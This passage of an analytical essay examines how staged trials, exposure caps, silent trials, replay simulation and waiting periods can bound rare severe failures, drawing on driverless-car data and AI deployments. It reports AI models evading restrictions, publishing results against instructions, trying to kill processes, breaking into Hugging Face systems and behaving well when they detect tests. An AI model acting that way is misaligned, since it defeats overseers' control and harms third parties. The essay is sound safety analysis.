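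A single fix can also work across many combinations of circumstances. A driver who has learned not to hit things doesn't need a separate lesson for a woman walking a bicycle. An AI system with good general reasoning might likewise handle most unusual situations without being trained on each one, but it could still pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

### Why use at scale can differ from a trial

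Even if small and large failures share a cause, that cause may not be active during the trial. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that an AI system in use will always meet conditions its training did not cover, because the world is too varied and keeps changing. He mentions networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on those from other hospitals. A trial in a single hospital could have missed this, however long it lasted.

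Experiments with a video game called CoinRun show that good performance in training can be misleading. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to collect it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the program went past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. It had learned to reach the wall, which in training was no different from collecting the coin.

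Plaut proposes that the system recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help, but he reports only moderate success so far. In CoinRun, some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods had a fixed chance of asking at each step, so the longer the program went without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked. That worked because going to the wrong place did no harm in this game.

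Conditions also change as a deployment grows. A public release will attract many more people who want to misuse the system than a trial with a few hundred volunteers will. Staff who check every answer during a trial may stop once the system has done well for a year.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave this as one reason to distrust safety tests, and the *International AI Safety Report*, published by a large international group of experts in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This can happen without a plan to deceive if training rewarded good behavior in situations that look like tests and had less effect elsewhere. However, a model that did intend to hide something would have good reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

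Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. The failure rate in testing will be a tenth of the rate in use. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000, but only 300 of these tests provided any information, so the real bound is one in 100. Developers usually can't make this correction because they don't know what share of tests the model recognized.

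A trial deployment has an advantage here because the work is real and a model has less reason to doubt that it is. But Plaut points out that moving from supervised to unsupervised use is a change of conditions, and it is the change that matters most if a model behaves well only under supervision. A model that can tell close monitoring from light monitoring could pass a carefully watched trial and misbehave later. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the same level of monitoring as access expands, though that becomes expensive.

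### The evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars have had a long trial deployment in which failures can kill. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Americans suffer about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

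A year later, in *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting until driverless cars were nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Across a wide range of assumptions, the earlier start saved more lives, in many cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, cites RAND's research to explain why it doesn't wait for the technology to mature fully.

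Self-driving cars are a favorable case for early deployment. Human driving, the alternative, kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and a single crash can kill only the people near it. The case would be weaker if a faulty update could make thousands of cars crash on the same day.

The argument also requires knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer, which would take tens of billions of miles to establish from deaths alone. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) similarly concludes that proving safety across many environments will require billions of miles. A company that deploys the cars before then has to judge their safety by less serious crashes and assume that fatal ones follow the same pattern. In practice, Kalra and Groves's case therefore depends on small failures being a good guide to large ones.

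So far, the results for less serious crashes are very good. Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Crashes avoided, compared with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |

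By these numbers, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction is larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general, so judging Waymo by its less serious crashes would have been slightly too pessimistic.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for unreported ones, but makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison measures improvement over current drivers, not over a careful one. Waymo also pools all its software versions, which makes the estimate more precise but could hide a problem in the newest version.

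An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. It found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. But it also found that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

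Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, about three people would have died over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. To compensate, Waymo reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but they can't reveal kinds that only driverless cars would have.

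Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little. In November 2026, California ordered the company off its freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company then stopped freeway rides nationwide (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026). Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not shown how the cars would handle roadworks at freeway speed. However, the problem came to light after two incidents, and Waymo could withdraw from freeways without shutting down the rest of its service.

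Noticing a failure early doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Waymo's cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company issued a recall in December 2025 to fix this with a software update. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The federal regulator opened a new investigation in November 2026. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March.

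Software was not always the only cause. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin in January 2026 in which a remote human assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a question from the car. The car then drove past a school bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The warning argument depends on near misses like this one, which was harmless and was noticed, but involved a mistake that could kill a child. However, engineers who looked only at the driving software would have missed part of the cause.

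The failure that ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was harder to foresee. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so a record of minor collisions would have given the company little reason to doubt this response.

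Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging at first. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business. In *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, Alvarez (2026) reports that industry veteran Brad Templeton thinks Cruise's handling of the aftermath contributed to its shutdown, even though Cruise did not cause the initial collision. Other companies and regulators can learn from a failure only if the operator reports it accurately, but operators have the strongest reason to conceal the most important failures.

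In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas threw a pedestrian into the lane of an empty Waymo, and he later died. The Waymo had already slowed from 24 miles an hour to about 5 and stopped immediately after the impact. Alvarez notes that Waymo shared details of the car's speed and response with the police and the public. A single case can't show whether the industry learned from Cruise, but sharing such details makes learning possible.

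### The evidence from OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running language model provides similar evidence. The company had paused limited internal use after the model tried to get around restrictions. Some of these failures revealed that OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, which could have led to more serious failures. Training the model to remember its instructions made it behave better throughout these tasks. OpenAI also let users see more of what the model was doing and added a monitor that could pause a session and ask the user to look more closely.

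Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. The replays were inexact because the model doesn't always act the same way and OpenAI could not perfectly recreate the original conditions.

OpenAI sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, since no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. This is partly convincing, because the company fixed at least part of the problem before giving more people access.

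Wentworth's concern about hidden problems applies to the repairs. A model trained to do well on tests made from past incidents may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways that neither the tests nor the monitor would catch. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behavior in production, which counts against the second possibility. But the company can count only the misbehavior it detects. It could get better evidence by leaving some incidents out of training and checking whether the model also improves on those.

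A less favorable reading is that the mild outcomes were partly luck. The model published results on GitHub against instructions, and they happened to be a harmless improvement to a public benchmark. If it had published private customer data, the same failure would have done serious harm and been just as impossible to undo.

In one case that the new safeguards missed, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. This had no effect only because the command happened to time out. The damage would probably have been limited to that machine, so OpenAI's rating of low severity is reasonable. In another case, the model searched other machines without a good reason, but failed to get into those belonging to other employees.

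A few mild incidents are also weak evidence of how often a severe one would occur. Suppose that either one in ten incidents is severe or one in 1,000 is, and that the two rates seem equally likely. Five mild incidents in a row lower the probability of the one-in-ten rate only from 50 percent to 37 percent. If incidents are independent, it would take about 30 mild ones in a row to bring that probability below 5 percent.

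OpenAI's decisions to limit access, watch the model and stop when it saw trouble deserve credit for the early discovery, but they do not explain why the published results were harmless. The July repairs also did not prevent related trouble elsewhere. In September, OpenAI paused training after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks. Monitoring and pauses can keep a failure from happening again, but the harm from its first occurrence depends on what the model can access at the time.

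## Limiting what each use can lose

Monitoring and repairs make failures rarer. An operator can also make the worst failures less severe, for example by giving a coding agent a copy of a database instead of the original. An *exposure cap* is a limit on the loss from a single failure. With a cap, the operator doesn't have to predict how the system will fail, and a known maximum loss replaces the part of the loss distribution that a trial can't measure.

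### What a cap does to a heavy tail

In the running example, each use gains 1, one use in 1,000 fails, and a failure costs at least 100. At a tail index of 1.1, the average failure costs 1,100, so the operator loses 0.1 per use. Now suppose that no failure can cost more than $C$, and that any failure which would have cost more costs exactly $C$. The average failure then costs

$$100 + \int_{100}^{C} \left(\frac{100}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx.$$

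With a cap of 10,000 and an index of 1.1, the integral is about 369, so the average loss per failure is 469 and each use gains 0.53 on average. The cap affects only one failure in 158, but without it the system would lose on average. At an index of 1, the average loss per failure is infinite without the cap and about 560 with it.

The table shows the net gain per use under different caps. The last row uses the index that insurance data suggest for the number of victims in cyber events.

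| Tail index | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1 million | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.81 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 1.1 | +0.69 | +0.53 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.44 | −0.02 | Infinite loss |
| 0.74 | +0.58 | +0.01 | −2.93 | Infinite loss |

With a cap of 1,000, the operator doesn't need to know the tail index. The average loss per failure can't exceed 1,000, so a system that fails once in 1,000 uses at least breaks even on average. The operator still has to know the failure rate, because if the system failed twice as often, the cap would have to be 500 to give the same assurance.

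A cap also makes a trial's estimate of the average loss more precise. At an index of 1.1 and a cap of 10,000, the average loss over 100 failures has a standard error of about 108, which is small enough to show that the true average is well below the break-even point of 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many failures with the cap and about 2,000 times as many without it.

However, a cap usually makes the system less useful. If the restrictions reduced the gain per use from 1 to 0.5, the operator in the second row would have a net gain of only 0.03 with a cap of 10,000. If they reduced the gain per use below 0.47, the operator would do better with the safe default.

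### When a cap is real

The arithmetic assumes that losses stop at the cap. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, break down the expected harm from an AI agent as banks do expected loan losses. They multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by its *blast radius*, which is how much the action can reach. Several common restrictions reduce severity and blast radius, but each can still leave the worst case possible.

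Restricting an agent's permissions works best when something other than the agent enforces the restriction. If a purchasing agent can draw only on an account containing $10,000, the bank will refuse to pay out more. But the agent may ignore an instruction to spend no more than $10,000. OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub after being told to post them only to Slack. The limit must also cover everything the agent can do before someone stops it. A limit of $10,000 per payment allows a loss of $10 million if the agent can make 1,000 payments overnight.

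Choosing reversible actions limits the loss only if someone notices the mistake while it is still reversible. An agent that deletes files does little lasting harm if there are backups, unless it can delete those too. Nobody can take back private data once strangers have copied it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention, not detection or reversibility, can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit. But they assume that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. If a person must approve a payment before the bank sends it, review can prevent the loss.

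Low-stakes tasks are safer on average, but a task that is usually low-stakes can still have a severe worst case. A hospital might let its triage model sort only patients with minor complaints, but one of them could be having a heart attack. Limiting the number of users reduces harm that builds up gradually, such as slightly worse advice to everyone. It does much less to prevent harm from a single use, such as helping one person make a weapon.

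Insurance isn't a cap in this sense, because it limits only what the operator pays and leaves the total harm unchanged.

### Shared causes and failures that spread

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the same system, with losses capped at 10,000 per copy. If the copies fail independently, very few will fail on the same day, but a faulty update could make them all fail together and lose up to 10 million. The average loss per use doesn't reveal this difference, because it is the same in both cases if each copy fails equally often. Anyone who has to survive the worst day should multiply the cap by the number of copies that could fail at once. If a loss above 1 million would be irrecoverable, at most 100 copies should run under this cap.

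Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, show that when many agents depend on one model, adding more agents doesn't reduce the shared part of the risk. Their numbers are illustrative, but according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of real deployments. It also warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off an economic slowdown.

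Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of related claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why insurers can't treat such an error like a hurricane. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its severity rises with something measurable, such as wind speed, but neither is true of a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses share.

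A failure can also spread from one system to another. Suppose each failure causes an average of $m$ further failures in connected systems, all capped at 10,000. If $m$ is below 1, a chain that starts with one failure contains $1/(1-m)$ failures on average. At a tail index of 1.1, the average cost of a chain is then

$$\frac{469}{1-m}.$$

When $m$ is 0.5, this is 938, and the operator barely breaks even. When $m$ is 0.9, it is 4,690, and each use loses about 3.7 on average. If $m$ reaches 1, the average is infinite unless the chain runs out of systems to affect. In standard models of such chains, the number of failures then has a heavy tail with an index of 1/2, so the total loss is heavy-tailed again even though each separate loss is capped.

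Keeping systems apart reduces $m$. If an agent exchanges messages with 20 others and each has a 10 percent chance of picking up a fault, $m$ is about 2. With five contacts, $m$ is about 0.5. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a compromised agent may also persuade others to do something harmful. Separate networks don't contain that failure if agents on different networks still act on one another's messages.

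### Running a system without acting on its output

The strictest limit allows no loss, as when the hospital ran its triage model on real patients without showing the nurse its answers. Researchers call this a *silent trial*.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model from a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data. In a silent trial with 150 new patients, it scored 0.50 because it classified almost every kidney as obstructed.

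The researchers suspected that the new patients' ages, or which kidney was affected, had lowered the model's score, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the score to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with 202 patients, although it correctly cleared only 54 percent of the healthy kidneys. Because the trials were silent, the hospital found and fixed a complete failure without exposing any patient to it.

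A silent trial is less informative about harm. If the triage model would have sent an urgent patient to the back of the queue, the hospital discovers the mistake, but the nurse has already prevented the harm. The hospital can therefore estimate how often the model fails but has to guess how much harm the failures would have caused. For a system with heavy-tailed losses, the severity of failures matters more than their frequency. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one doctors care about, which helps only if the correlation also holds for the worst cases.

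A silent trial also cannot show whether using the system would improve care. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, explain that once staff act on predictions, the system becomes part of the treatment and researchers need other methods, ideally a randomized trial. A system that works can appear less accurate, because when a warning leads a doctor to prevent a crisis, the records show what looks like a false alarm. The human reviews used for comparison can also be wrong. The paper cites a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human reviewers were the reviewers' mistakes.

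### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation applies the same idea to chat models. Williams and colleagues had a new model answer past conversations, so no user received the replies.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and fixed the predictions before looking at the results from real use. They improved the simulation after the model's release but before seeing those results. Across several GPT-5 releases, OpenAI says the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15.

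For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which categories they will be in.

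Most of the largest errors came from an imperfect imitation of the real product. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates but didn't. With a perfect imitation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The models did usually classify the simulated conversations as real. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests.

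Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the code, records of earlier responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model had to identify the real session in a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra help, the simulated session was chosen only 11.6 percent of the time.

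The method has other limits besides missing very rare failures. It regenerates a single reply, so it doesn't show how a user would respond or how a small mistake might grow. The conversations come from people using an older model, who had no reason to ask for things it couldn't do. The study of ChatGPT also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The automated graders that look for misbehavior rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which a future model might learn to disguise.

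Outsiders also lack access to real conversations, which are private. OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post that the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Recent private data gave an average error of 1.75. A public collection of older chats gave an average error of 2.44, which is accurate enough for a rough outside check.

### Conformal policy control

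Replay shows what a new system would do. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use past records to decide how far a new system may depart from an old one in live use. A *policy* here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

The method starts with a safe policy, whose average loss is within the user's tolerance, and an optimized policy, which is expected to give better results but may be unsafe. Suppose the user of a coding agent will accept breakage up to 5 percent of the time. Small edits break something in 1 percent of cases, and large rewrites in 10 percent. The safe version of the agent makes small edits 90 percent of the time and large rewrites 10 percent of the time, while the optimized version makes small edits 20 percent of the time and large rewrites 80 percent. At those rates, the safe version breaks something 1.9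 percent of the time and the optimized version 8.2 percent.

The method combines the two policies by limiting how much more likely an action can become. For a limit $\beta$, the new probability of an action $a$ is proportional to

$$\min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\}.$$

A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy. In the example, a $\beta$ of 1.6 gives small edits a weight of 0.2 and rewrites a weight of 0.16. The agent then makes rewrites 44 percent of the time and breaks something exactly 5 percent of the time.

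The user doesn't know the 1 percent and 10 percent figures and has to estimate the risk from *calibration data*, which are records of what the safe policy did and what went wrong. At this $\beta$, rewrites are 4.4 times as common as under the safe policy, so each recorded rewrite gets a weight of 4.4 and each small edit a weight of about 0.6. The method then adds an imaginary record with the largest possible loss, in case the data may have missed something. This raises the estimated risk by about 0.4 percentage points with 1,000 records and about 4 points with 100, so with 100 records the agent would have to stay much closer to the safe policy.

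Finally, the method starts with a safe value of $\beta$ and increases it, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. The order matters because estimating the risk of many policies and choosing the boldest that seemed safe would tend to select one whose risk had been underestimated.

If losses lie between 0 and $B$ and the tolerance is $\tau$, Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\text{expected loss} \le \tau + \max(\tau,\, B-\tau)\,\varepsilon,$$

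where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in proportion, when one record replaces another. The promise is therefore slightly weaker than the tolerance itself. The proof also assumes exact weights for the records, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the experiments use approximations.

In one experiment, a program chose which data to learn from in three datasets, covering robot arms, airfoils and healthcare use. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the target of 20 percent while reducing prediction error, in some cases to a lower level than without the constraint. In a second experiment, a small language model designed sequences for a test that imitates protein engineering. With no limit on unusable designs, over 80 percent of its designs were soon unusable. A limit that tolerated more than 60 percent unusable designs gave slightly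 better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

A third experiment tested a related method, which removes doubtful claims from medical answers written by GPT-3.5. The method kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

These results support the claim that caution can sometimes improve exploration. But an unusable design in a simulated test wastes only a little computation, and a tolerance of 60 percent would be unacceptable for a dangerous failure. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the method would perform where failures are rare and severe.

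### Why a limit on average risk is not enough

The experiments on choosing data and designing sequences counted violations but ignored their severity. In the running example, under a limit of one failure in 1,000 uses, a system with a tail index of 2 and one with a tail index of 1 are equally acceptable, although the first gains 0.8 per use and the second has an infinite expected loss.

If the method measures actual losses instead, the amount of data it needs depends heavily on the largest possible loss, $B$. Suppose the operator will accept an average loss of 1 per use, the break-even point. If losses are capped at 10,000, the imaginary record alone uses up this tolerance unless there are about 10,000 real records, even before any reweighting. If the cap is 10 million, it takes about 10 million records. Without a cap, no amount of data is enough, and the method falls back on the safe policy.

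The guarantee weakens too. With a cap of 10,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, it allows the expected loss to exceed the tolerance by about 10, or ten times the gain from each use. Conformal policy control therefore can't replace an exposure cap. The operator has to establish the cap by other means before the method can usefully bound the average loss.

Even a valid guarantee holds only on average across situations and sets of calibration data, so a policy could meet it and still be dangerous for one kind of patient. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the mix of situations also has to stay stable for the guarantee to apply.

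### What a confined trial leaves unknown

These safeguards all limit what an operator can learn from a trial about unconfined use. Suppose two systems have tail indices of 1.1 and 1. With a cap of 10,000, the average loss per failure is 469 for the first and 560 for the second. After 100 failures, the operator can be fairly confident that capped use is worthwhile but can't reliably tell the two systems apart. Without the cap, the first would lose an average of 0.1 per use and the second would have an infinite expected loss. Good results under the cap are therefore a reason to continue capped use but only weak evidence for removing the cap.

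Other safeguards leave different gaps in the evidence. Testing an agent without internet access doesn't show what it would do with access, just as Waymo's long record on city streets didn't show how its cars would handle freeway roadworks. A silent trial doesn't show how staff would react to the system, and replay doesn't show how users would. Under conformal policy control, actions that the safe policy rarely takes remain rare. With a $\beta$ of 100, the agent might take an action about once in 10,000 times if the safe policy takes it once in a million, and it would never take an action that the safe policy never takes. The agent therefore gathers the least evidence about its most novel actions, which are often the reason for wanting the new system.

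An operator can reduce this drawback by letting the system choose freely while limiting the consequences of its choices. For example, a purchasing agent could be given what looks like access to a company's full account, with a simulated bank handling the payments. The operator would then see whether the agent tries to spend far too much, which an account holding $10,000 might never reveal. The simulation has to be realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would with real money, and it still can't show how real suppliers would respond to the orders.

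## Rules for starting, widening and stopping a trial

Caps, simulations and silent trials leave some questions that only real use can answer. Someone has to decide who must agree to a trial, what evidence should come first and, once it is running, how quickly it may grow and what should end it.

### Who agrees to the experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) proposed treating the introduction of any new technology into society as an experiment. Most of a technology's social effects can't be predicted, though people usually judge technologies by trying to predict them. Van de Poel therefore borrows the principles of medical research on human subjects: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. He adds responsibility to this list, as *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* explains.

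Van de Poel turns the principles into sixteen conditions. Some concern the experiment's design. There must be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and the experimenters must monitor the risks, contain them as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. Others concern the people exposed. They should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be free to withdraw, and vulnerable people need extra protection or a particular benefit. If harm can't be reversed, the people harmed should be compensated.

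A hospital that put its triage model to work without first running it silently would fail the first condition. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies the framework to biofuels, adds that calling something an experiment implies that people can cancel or adjust it. By that standard, a deployment that nobody can reverse isn't an experiment, even if people learn from it.

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company announcing "gradual iterative deployment" of a drug with known safety problems. Nobody would accept this. Drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who have given informed consent, and Mizrahi thinks AI companies should have to do the same.

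OpenAI changed its rules for GPT-3 after a pilot, so Mizrahi goes too far in saying that gradual release does nothing to address safety problems. But the complaint about consent is a good one, because most people who use a new chatbot don't know which of its behaviors the developer is still trying to understand.

Even perfect consent from users would not cover the people most exposed to a severe failure. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the evaluation. Similarly, pedestrians can't opt out of a trial of driverless cars without avoiding the streets where the cars drive.

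Van de Poel's answer is to inform the people affected and also have a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment. This seems right for harms that spread beyond the participants. But if the operator doesn't know the tail index, the approving body can't know how large a loss it is accepting, and neither can an individual volunteer. An exposure cap helps here too, because it gives them a definite worst case to accept or refuse.

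### Sandboxes and real-world tests in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of these conditions into law. It provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a developer tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The Act's original timetable gave each member state until August 2026 to set up at least one. A developer that follows the plan in good faith does not face administrative fines but remains liable for harm to others. The authorities can suspend the testing if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk.

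Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox for listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The developer must submit a plan to the authorities and, in most cases, obtain informed consent from participants, who can withdraw at any time. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the risk immediately or else suspend the test. The test may last six months and can be extended once, by six more.

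These rules are sensible for ordinary failures, but the time limit makes rare ones hard to find. A hospital that sorted ten patients a day would have about 1,800 cases after six months. If it saw no failures, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was probably below one in 600. After a full year, the bound would be about one in 1,200. Requiring outputs to be reversible also protects a patient only if someone notices the mistake in time, for example if a nurse moves the patient back to the front of the queue before the patient's heart stops.

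The list of high-risk uses also misses much of what AI companies do with their own models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that internal use can create unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights can be dangerous because someone might steal them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore wants evaluation and security measures to begin earlier in development.

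### Waiting before the first use

Requiring a wait is one way to secure time for such work. Existing testing periods are short. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period among recent models at the time.

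These periods end with public release, and a company may have been using the model internally for much longer. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. A company that holds back only the public version still exposes itself, and perhaps others, to whatever the model does internally.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period before a developer uses a new model internally. The developer would give an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to appear. Training could continue in the meantime.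 In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

The hash is useful because without it a developer could test one version and deploy another. The proposal is less precise about which models it covers. The wait applies once any version is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete a wait. The developer is the first to judge whether that is so, and faces a penalty for judging wrongly.

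In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive opposed a general pause but included speed limits among five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. The wait is mainly meant to keep AI systems from speeding up the development of their successors too much.

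Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, doubt that a waiting period would slow AI development much. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, they estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one. This is a serious objection to using the wait to slow development, but it also suggests that the wait would set a developer back fairly little, which is a point in favor of using it for testing.

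Waiting longer before use begins gives a developer more time to test, but rare failures can still go undetected. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 realistic test tasks a day. Ten days without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a million, and 90 days would put it below about one in three million. At the second rate, 100 million tasks would still produce about 33 failures. If each task takes five days, a ten-day wait allows only two consecutive rounds of testing. Extra testing also won't reveal failures that depend on real users or that the model avoids when it recognizes a test, and waiting doesn't help anyone respond faster once use begins.

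### How a clean record can justify a larger trial

A common way to expand a trial is to start small and enlarge it as long as nothing goes wrong. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out when this is justified for driverless cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their approach as "confidence bootstrapping". They use safe operation so far to make a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead, and that prediction determines the next stage of deployment.

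The approach is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and people can rarely justify so many numbers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that assessors can make useful claims from much more limited knowledge. They state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

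Here is a simple version. The operator believes with probability $\theta$ that the system is free of a certain kind of severe failure. Otherwise it has a flaw, and $q$ is the unknown chance that a flawed system gets through one use safely. After $n$ clean uses, the chance of at least one severe failure in the next $m$ uses is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,q^{n}\,(1-q^{m})}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,q^{n}}.$$

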